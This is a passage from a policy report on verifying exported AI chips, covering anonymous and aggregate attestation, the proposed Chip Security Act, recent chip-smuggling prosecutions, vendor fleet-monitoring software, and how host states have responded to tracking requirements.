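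The sanitizer could add a hidden message, so the operator has to trust it to preserve anonymity. In a fuller version of their paper, Faonio and colleagues suggest passing each signature through several sanitizers, only one of which would need good secret randomness to preserve anonymity. The published version leaves dividing the sanitizer's role to future research. For AI chips, the host state and the operator could each run a sanitizer. The overseer would lose nothing, since a dishonest sanitizer cannot forge a signature.

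Existing AI chips do not produce signatures that a sanitizer could change. A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary report would offer similar protection, because the overseer would never see the chip's signature and the operator's computer would supply the randomness in the proof. With either method, a tampered chip could still send a signal by varying how long it took to answer, so the operator would also need to release all answers at a fixed time.

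## The Chip Security Act and smuggling cases: per-chip identity or aggregate proof

Anonymous signatures and property proofs give an overseer less information than ordinary attestation does. Whether an export authority could do its job with less information depends on what the law requires and how the authority catches smugglers. In the United States, that authority is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require checks on exported AI chips but let Commerce decide how much the checks reveal.

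### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. Their original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Huizenga offered a much looser version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Commerce would have a year, and each exported data-centre AI chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be any of these:

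- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- another mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern, such as China

The bill's "attestations" are statements made by a company, not signed by a chip. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or satisfy the Commerce Department that it is reliable. It must also keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option already relies on an aggregate claim, since the company vouches for all its chips at once.

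The last option could allow anonymous schemes. A census alone probably wouldn't qualify, because a chip can respond from any country, but anonymously signed pings might. The bill does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, which favours schemes that run in firmware or on the operator's servers. Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and company, so it could accept anonymous checks from an ally's data centres and require serial numbers elsewhere.

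Who would have to report what is unsettled. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 required Commerce to write a reporting duty into its final rule, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Somebody would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. In the June version, the rule "may" include this duty, and Commerce would ask for public comment on whom it should cover. A company whose chips all passed would have nothing to send, because the duty applies only to failures.

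A separate clause would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Commerce could require anyone who designs, sells, ships, guards or oversees the chips to supply the information. The department could therefore rely only on reports of exceptions or build a complete register, and switch between the two without another vote in Congress. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

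Supporters sometimes overstate the bill's safeguards. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The clause in the June text is weaker, because it states only that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch and does not prohibit one. Shao (2026), a law-journal note, criticises the bill for ambiguous language and for lacking enforcement mechanisms. The June text does treat a violation as a violation of the main export control law, with its existing penalties, but it leaves "reliable verification" undefined.

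### Progress through Congress

The House committee approved its version of the bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July 2026 the Senate was preparing to add the bill and two other export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House advanced its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

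On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the package needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Congress has passed a defence authorization every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though its final wording could differ from the June text. If it passes in December 2026 with the same deadlines, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027.

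The AI Overwatch Act, one of the companion bills, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government currently allows the older H200 into China case by case. A check that hid the chip's model would therefore be of little use to BIS, because an H200 in Shanghai might be legal while a B200 would not be.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and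 NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is not neutral evidence, but it fits what others have found. He had already argued in 2025 that NVIDIA's chips contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts interviewed for Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed. Developers have since demonstrated pings on H100s, and NVIDIA now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its own location software.

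The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Making a chip answer a ping is a modest software task, but it is harder to make thousands of data centres comply and to keep false alarms low enough for BIS to follow up, and nobody has tried it on that scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature could also give attackers a way into the systems that depend on the chips. Audits and company statements avoid that risk and were feasible long before AI chips existed.

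### How smugglers hid chips, and what exposed them

In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company near Los Angeles, with sending AI chips to China without a licence. The export papers for at least 20 shipments named freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients. Payment records exposed the scheme because they showed that companies in Hong Kong and China, not the named recipients, had paid ALX. One of those companies had sent $1 million. Investigators then searched the defendants' phones and found messages about routing chips through Malaysia.

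A Texas case that the department announced in December 2025 involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. According to prosecutors, people in the wider network removed NVIDIA's labels in American warehouses, replaced them with the name of an invented company, "Sandkyan", and described the goods as ordinary computer parts. Here too the money could be traced, and Hao Global had received more than $50 million that originated in China.

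The largest case is an indictment in New York in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, arranged about $2.5 billion in server sales to a company in Southeast Asia that sent many of them on to China. They allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors. Surveillance video showed people peeling off serial-number labels with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites the $2.5 billion as a reason to pass the Act.

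The serial numbers in evidence in the New York case were part of the deception. A printed label identifies a server only while it stays attached. Auditors could have exposed the scheme by switching on a random sample of servers and connecting to them directly, because a dummy could not have signed a fresh nonce. Even anonymous signatures would have worked, since the auditors needed to know only whether the machines were real. The case also supports Rehman's complaint that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which would leave less time to set up a warehouse.

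US authorities have also hidden location devices in selected shipments that they thought might be going to China, according to a Reuters report recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device tracks the box it is hidden in, and is useful only if investigators already suspect the buyer.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published further evidence in September 2026. It searched Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers, and described three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China:

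- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials.
- Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, has owners who may have ties to China.

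C4ADS thinks its totals almost certainly understate the problem, since it could count only chips named in the documents. Shipment size matters for the choice of method. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, an average shipment in the second group contained about nine chips, few enough to pass as normal breakage in a large data centre.

The Megaspeed finding raises the separate problem of hidden control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and what for. If a company under hidden Chinese control keeps its chips in Malaysia, each chip can pass every location check under its real serial number. Neither full identities nor anonymous proofs would reveal who controls the company, so BIS would have to investigate its owners.

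### What each enforcement task needs

Suppose again that BIS has licensed the export of 10,000 chips and that 300 of them do not respond. The table compares three kinds of evidence: a proven total, pseudonyms that change every month, and permanent identities.

| Task | Proven total | Monthly pseudonyms | Full identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a shortfall | Enough, if no chip can count twice | Enough | More than necessary |
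| Find the missing chips | No | Only chips that still answer | Only chips that still answer, or that an inspector comes across |
| Name the responsible buyer | The licence holder | The licence holder | Later buyers too, if someone records resales |
| Prove it in court | Perhaps a failure to report | Perhaps a failure to report | Ties a recovered chip to a sale, but does not prove intent |
| Cut off support | For the whole buyer | For one chip until the month ends | For one chip permanently |

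Detecting a shortfall takes more than subtraction, because some chips are always out of service. If each of the 10,000 chips independently had a 1% chance of being down, about 100 would be missing in a typical month, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 20, so an operator who sold 50 chips would stand out. But if BIS didn't know whether the normal failure rate was 0.5% or 1.5%, anything from 50 to 150 missing chips would look ordinary. Identities would help here, since a chip that stays missing for a year is more suspicious than one that comes back from repair. A longer census period gives much of the same information.

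Finding smuggled chips depends mostly on evidence other than their serial numbers. An inspector can use a serial number to recognize a chip but not to locate it, and a chip that never goes online can't respond to a remote check under any scheme. In the three prosecutions, shipping and payment records pointed to the places and people involved. Serial numbers become useful once someone has a suspect chip, because the manufacturer's records show who first bought it.

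**Naming the buyer** may not require per-chip identity if each licence has its own anonymous group. A chip recovered in Shenzhen could prove that it belonged to a batch of 10,000 sold to one company in Malaysia without revealing which chip it was. That would be enough to start questioning the company, unless it had lawfully resold 2,000 of the chips to three others. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS require a notification for every export and change of ownership, and these notices could be used either to update a register of serial numbers or to move the resold chips into a new group.

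**In court**, American prosecutors have to prove a willful violation to win a criminal export case. A shortfall does not show why the chips are missing. The messages, false labels and payments in the earlier cases are better evidence of intent than any signature from a chip. Prosecutors would still want to identify a particular diverted chip, and joint opening could do that if the chip had signed something. Civil penalties are easier to impose because BIS does not have to prove intent. If the final rule includes a reporting duty, an operator who knew of the 300 missing chips and did not report them could face a penalty for that alone, and a total would be good evidence of the failure to report.

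**Cutting off support** can mean refusing the buyer new licences, which BIS can do knowing only the buyer's name. But to refuse repairs, firmware or cloud services to one diverted chip, the manufacturer has to identify that chip. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and would have to present it before connecting. An anonymous credential that expired every month could serve as that licence, but whoever renewed it would still have to know which chips to refuse.

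### The case for knowing each chip's place

CSET wants one party to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, verifying that the chip is there, and reporting it if it is elsewhere, because chips may change hands several times. If every seller is responsible only for its own customers, a chip can pass through three companies and end up with nobody responsible for it, while each company can say that it delivered the chip properly.

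The smuggling cases support this argument. All three involved intermediaries, and the paperwork at each step looked plausible by itself. A single record that listed a chip in Malaysia would have contradicted any later evidence of it in China. Totals are much easier to manipulate across a chain of sales. If 40 companies each lose nine chips, 360 chips are gone, but no company's shortfall looks unusual. Comparing serial numbers found in China with one register would show whether those chips had passed through the same broker.

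A register of chip identities also remains useful when the first check fails, because it can be compared with new evidence at any time. A wrong count cannot be corrected later, except with one of the linking schemes described earlier.

### The case for totals and exceptions

The opposing argument is that a list of millions of chips in the right place would not help BIS investigators much. They need the short list of chips in the wrong place, or of companies that cannot account for theirs. Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, though Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress raised the bureau's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23%.

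A complete register would also create a security risk, because it would show the size, location and equipment of every foreign data centre with American AI chips. A spy or competitor could get all of that from one break-in.

Aggregate counts might still deter established companies from diverting chips. Suppose, hypothetically, that an operator could make an extra $4 million by diverting 400 chips, or $10,000 per chip, and that losing its export licence would cost it $20 million in future profit. Diversion would stop being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded 20%. A monthly count could probably achieve that detection rate without identifying any chip.

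This calculation fails for companies with no future business to lose. ALX was a small firm that prosecutors say began trading soon after the controls took effect, and Sandkyan did not exist. Someone who sets up a company for one purchase doesn't care if it never gets another licence. Aggregate proofs therefore suit large operators with a reputation and a long-term need for chips, while sales through brokers and new companies call for per-chip identities. The June text would allow this division because it lets Commerce vary the requirements by party.

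### Identities with the manufacturer, anomalies with the overseer

CSET would allow BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party to hold the list. One compromise could be that the manufacturer holds the full list and tells the overseer only about problems. CAIS Action Fund already describes the Act in similar terms, with companies rather than the government proving where the chips are.

The manufacturer would record the buyer and intended site of each of the 10,000 chips, and update the record after a resale. The independent company running the landmarks would tell the manufacturer which chips had failed. In the earlier census example, the manufacturer could explain 110 of the 300 absences from its records, so it would send BIS the serial numbers and buyers' names for the other 190, and BIS would learn nothing about any chip that passed.

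The main weakness is that a manufacturer earns money from the buyers it would have to report. If it reports nothing, there may have been nothing wrong, or it may have chosen not to look.

BIS could check the manufacturer's records by random sampling. Each month the manufacturer would publish a hash of its records, so that it could not change them later without being detected. BIS would then pick chips at random and ask to see them and their records. If the manufacturer had concealed all 190 missing chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one about 62% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 94% of the time. Even with the larger sample, BIS would see the identities of only 1.5% of the chips.

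An anonymous census would be a cheaper check on the manufacturer, which would have to account for all 300 chips absent from the count. If it reported 90 as missing and 110 as harmlessly absent, 100 would remain unexplained. It could claim that more chips were being repaired, but an inspector can count the chips in a repair centre. The census works only if someone else certifies the chips for it, or shares that job with the manufacturer. Otherwise, the manufacturer could invent chips to fill the gap.

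The privacy that the compromise provides depends on what counts as an anomaly. If 1% of chips failed a check at random each month and the manufacturer reported them all, BIS would have the serial numbers of about 45% of the fleet after five years. The "reasonable time" for repairs in the June text would prevent most of these reports, but it would also give smugglers more time to move the chips.

The compromise also offers little protection against the US government. Under the clause on records, Commerce could order the manufacturer to hand over the whole list at any time. A foreign operator would have to trust Commerce not to do so, unless the party holding the identities were outside US jurisdiction or the system never collected them.

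## What cloud customers and host states have accepted or refused

No manufacturer is known to have offered buyers of AI chips anonymous attestation, so nobody has yet accepted or refused it. But companies and governments have responded to systems that do identify chips, and their responses give some idea of how much disclosure they will tolerate. Official acts, contracts and product choices are better evidence than public statements by interested parties. None of the evidence here comes from a survey, and much of it concerns buyers who badly needed NVIDIA's chips and had little room to refuse.

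Even if a host state accepts a form of attestation, overseers might not settle for less information than they want. For example, a host state might welcome anonymous reports that an overseer considers useless.

### NVIDIA's fleet software

Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA now requires of cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, began as a voluntary maintenance tool. In its first announcement, NVIDIA called it an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help operators find hot spots and failing parts. A program on each server, called an agent, sends data to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view it. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects, including the following:

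| Data | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Each GPU's serial number and unique identifier | Which chips the operator has |
| Public and private IP addresses, network hardware addresses | The site, and which machines are together |
| Versions of the GPU's firmware, driver and operating system | Configuration |
| The time the server last started | A way to link reports from the same server |
| GPU memory in use, clock speeds | How busy the chips are |

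Most of the reasons NVIDIA gives for collecting data concern maintenance. For example, it collects serial numbers to handle warranty claims and keep inventories. The agent collects data about the machine, not the content of customers' work.

NVIDIA's software agent cannot change a server's settings, its source code is public, and operators can save a sample of its output on their own machines to see what it contains. But the data goes to NVIDIA. If the operator of the 10,000 exported chips in the earlier example ran the agent, NVIDIA would have every serial number and probably enough network data to tell the four sites apart. Anonymous signatures could then hide the chips from the overseer only if NVIDIA kept its records private.

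Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, gave feedback on the software before its general release, while it was still optional. Their choice shows that some operators will share serial numbers with their supplier in return for fewer breakdowns. NVIDIA made the chips and could already identify them, so the companies gave up little, and their choice does not show that they would send the same list to a foreign government.

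Later adoption is weaker evidence of what operators want. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported early in November 2026 that NVIDIA required Southeast Asian providers to register with Fleet Intelligence before they could become official partners. The wider requirement followed on 30 November, the day before NVIDIA's chief executive was due to appear before Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites a Bloomberg report that called the overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The total of more than 100,000 monitored GPUs therefore doesn't show how many operators would have joined voluntarily.

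Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an American seller with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt the Fleet Intelligence software if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. He has an obvious interest in making sales. He complained that new US licensing rules would delay honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region", but he did not object to disclosing where the chips were.

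### AMD's shared key for cloud providers

AMD sells server processors that protect a customer's virtual machine from the cloud provider. Each chip normally signs attestations with its own unique key, but AMD also offers each provider a key that its chips can share, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a secret specific to that provider, and the provider loads the key into its processors in encrypted form. The key's certificate names the provider instead of the chip. The provider can also blank out the chip's identifier in the attestation report.

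A customer who checks such a report learns that the virtual machine is running on a genuine AMD processor belonging to that provider, but not which one. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, uses the VLEK for its virtual machines with this protection.

This product choice suggests that cloud customers will accept an attestation that doesn't identify the hardware, at least when it comes from a company they have a contract with. Providers may like this because customers can't use chip identities to map their fleets. Intel's withdrawal of EPID is weak evidence against this customer acceptance, because Intel's customers mainly wanted to check reports without relying on Intel's server.

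A provider-wide key would suit an overseer much less well. As with batch attestation, the overseer could not count the provider's chips, and anyone who stole the key could forge reports for all of them.

### Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Europe

In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, countries where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The bureau wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in other countries.

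Singapore's government responded that it did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws, and that it was reviewing the details with US authorities (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

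Malaysia went further towards accepting the rule. Two days after the US announcement, its government said that data centres would have to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth. On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

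These are official positions, though a government could still change them in negotiations. Malaysia objected to restrictions on who may invest there rather than to disclosures by chips. It had also acted against smuggling before the new rule, by requiring a permit from July 2025 to export or transship American AI chips. Malaysia seems to care more about access to chips and freedom to choose investors than about hiding where the chips are.

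Two large, state-backed buyers in the Gulf have also accepted conditions rather than go without chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell-generation chips each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department did not publish the detailed terms, so it is unclear whether they report individual serial numbers or only totals.

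European concerns are more about depending on American suppliers. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying it because they worried about American control through its software, faced rising costs and wanted autonomy. CSIS warns that tracking requirements could similarly drive AI chip buyers to suppliers in Europe or Israel, though nobody has shown that a buyer switched for that reason.

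Anonymous attestation would reduce this kind of dependence only slightly. It could prevent Americans from obtaining a list of European data centres if a European body issued the credentials, but European operators would still rely on an American company for chips, repairs and firmware.

### China's dispute with NVIDIA

The most serious accusation against AI chips came from China in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be switched off remotely. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China.

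Transformer links China's complaint to the Chip Security Act, which Congress was then considering. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches and argued that both were bad ideas. It repeated the denial when it announced Fleet Intelligence, adding that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. NVIDIA has an interest in denying the accusation, and outsiders cannot inspect enough of the chips to confirm the denial. But the regulator did not publicly prove its accusation either, and Chinese officials, who discouraged purchases of American chips that summer, had other reasons to do so. CSIS notes that the Chinese government had already used export controls to justify heavy investment in domestic chipmakers.

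Demand for the chips continued. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review found projects tied to restricted NVIDIA processors worth a combined 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) or more. Some of the buyers were universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes both planned and finished projects, so it overstates how many chips had arrived.

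Those buyers evidently did not see the alleged back doors as a reason to avoid NVIDIA. They may have thought the accusation was false, or cared more about computing power than the risk. They could also keep smuggled chips offline so that the chips could not report their location.

By November 2026 the public argument was about access to chips. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" the new US limits on renting advanced chips remotely and threatened countermeasures. The ministry's statement accused the United States of abusing export controls and did not mention back doors. It is unclear whether China's internet regulator still suspects that NVIDIA's chips contain them.

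### What overseers have asked for

The US government has been somewhat flexible about who holds information, but mostly unwilling to do without it. The Chip Security Act would let some companies simply state that all their chips are accounted for. NVIDIA's software leaves the fleet data with the operator and NVIDIA, and the operator uses it to verify chips in BIS audits. Under either arrangement, BIS could avoid keeping a complete register.

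For exports to China, however, the US government sets conditions that go beyond what any chip can attest. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some sales to China and Macau if, among other conditions, shipments of a product there do not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The rule also requires a list of remote users who are in China or seven other countries and territories, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them.

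An anonymous signature cannot replace that list, because the list identifies companies, not chips. A cloud company could hide which of its 10,000 chips a customer used and still have to name the customer. As US controls extend from who owns a chip to who rents it, operators may have to disclose more about their customers even if they disclose less about their chips.

Rival states negotiating a treaty might also want more than totals. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers an agreement in which governments allow only approved AI models and ban certain uses of them. He argues that an overseer could not detect violations from total training computation or from the split between training and running models. An operator could stay within limits on both while using an approved model for a banned purpose. The overseer would need evidence about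 individual workloads, though it would not have to see all of it directly.

### Two designs for states that distrust each other

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would build the overseer's checks into hardware that every side could examine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the AI chip's work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip.

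The guarantee processors could combine their records before disclosing anything. Suppose three groups of chips perform 2 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 operations to train one model. The processors could verify that one another's records were genuine, add them up and sign a statement that the total was below 10^25. The overseer would not learn the exact total or how the operator had divided the work.

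To earn trust, the designs and source code would be public, experts from rival states would review them, and inspectors would take sample components apart to check that they matched the designs. The processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on training, and changing them could require signatures from several major states. In one version, a chip would stop working unless its owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months.

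However, FlexHEGs would mainly protect information about what chips do and would not make the chips untraceable. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international body would probably need to register all powerful AI chips, because a state could otherwise use chips without the enclosure in a secret data centre. They also expect that a sufficiently secure version could take several years to develop.

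In a simple game-theoretic model, states would keep such an agreement if a state that cheated had at most a 75% chance of winning the race for AI, and if states thought that racing without coordination carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. They also had to value winning at most about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. These thresholds depend on the model's assumptions and are weak evidence of what any particular government would sign.

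Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, takes a different approach in a working draft. He assumes that a state will never fully trust a chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. His system therefore leaves the AI chips as they are and watches the cables between them:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data travelling through the operator's servers and hash it. The overseer receives only signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
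2. The overseer later picks some of the hashes at random and asks the operator to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the facility.
3. Those computers check that the data matches the hashes, test it against the agreed rules and release only an answer in an agreed format.
4. Processors from different supply chains repeat the security-critical calculations, and each side compares the results with those from equipment it trusts.

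The operator also receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they are not leaking secrets. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would protect the wiring, because cryptography would not reveal a server connected by an untapped cable.

This system would also be intrusive because the host state would have to admit foreign inspectors and the operator would have to keep detailed records of its customers' work. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1%. For 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, 1% would be $2.5 million, not counting the servers around them.

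Mismatches would also cause conflict, because a wrong hash could result from cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. False alarms could destroy the agreement if the overseer treated every mismatch as a violation, but a cheater could blame faulty equipment if the overseer accepted every excuse. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on steps for disclosing more data until they can tell which explanation is right.

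Petrie et al. and Cankaya all want overseers to adopt verification, so their confidence that states could accept it is not independent evidence. No state is known to have adopted either system.

### Would anonymity win acceptance?

NVIDIA has resisted tracking requirements partly because it fears that overseas customers will stop trusting its products, according to Transformer. Privacy technology would remove much of the objection from customers and host states if they mainly object to giving a foreign authority a list of chips and sites, but there is little evidence that they do. Malaysia objected to restrictions on investors, European buyers worry about dependence, and China's commerce ministry complained about lost access. Anonymous attestation would not solve any of these problems.

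Anonymous attestation bears more directly on China's earlier accusation, but a state that believes NVIDIA hid a tracking function in its chips has no reason to trust NVIDIA's anonymous signatures. For instance, a tampered chip could secretly encode its identity in the random numbers used in a signature.

One reply is to move the privacy protection out of the chip. The operator's own computer could receive the chip's ordinary report and produce a zero-knowledge proof about it, and the host state could run the relay that forwards the proof. The distrustful party would then control the equipment that protects its secrets. Another reply is to use open designs, though someone still has to confirm that the factory followed them. Cankaya proposes not relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust.

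None of the privacy measures would prevent remote disabling, the other half of the Chinese accusation. A chip can sign anonymously and still contain a hidden off switch. A host state that feared losing its data centres in a crisis would care much more about controlling firmware updates or buying from several manufacturers than about anonymity.

Critics also fear that limited monitoring will expand. According to CSIS, the original text of the Chip Security Act would have started with location checks and then had officials study further mechanisms, such as reducing a chip's performance. The government could have made these compulsory within two years. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has already expanded in a similar way. It began in 2025 as an optional maintenance service, and by the end of 2026 it was compulsory for a class of foreign companies and supported US government audits.

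Supporters of location checks answer that timing a chip's replies requires neither a back door nor a kill switch, as Transformer points out. This is true of the technique, but it doesn't limit what a government may demand later. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", but argue that requiring several rival states to approve each rule would make it hard for any one of them to misuse the system. They add that a version that only verifies claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. They also argue that governments convinced that AI is dangerous would probably impose some oversight anyway, perhaps with less privacy.

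The requirement for joint approval is their best answer, but it does not fit export controls, where one country sets the conditions and can change them alone. A buyer under export controls would need a different safeguard, such as chips that report nothing new unless the host state has also signed the firmware. The exporting state might accept that for a close ally. It would be much less likely to accept it for a country it suspected of helping smugglers, because that country could veto a better check.
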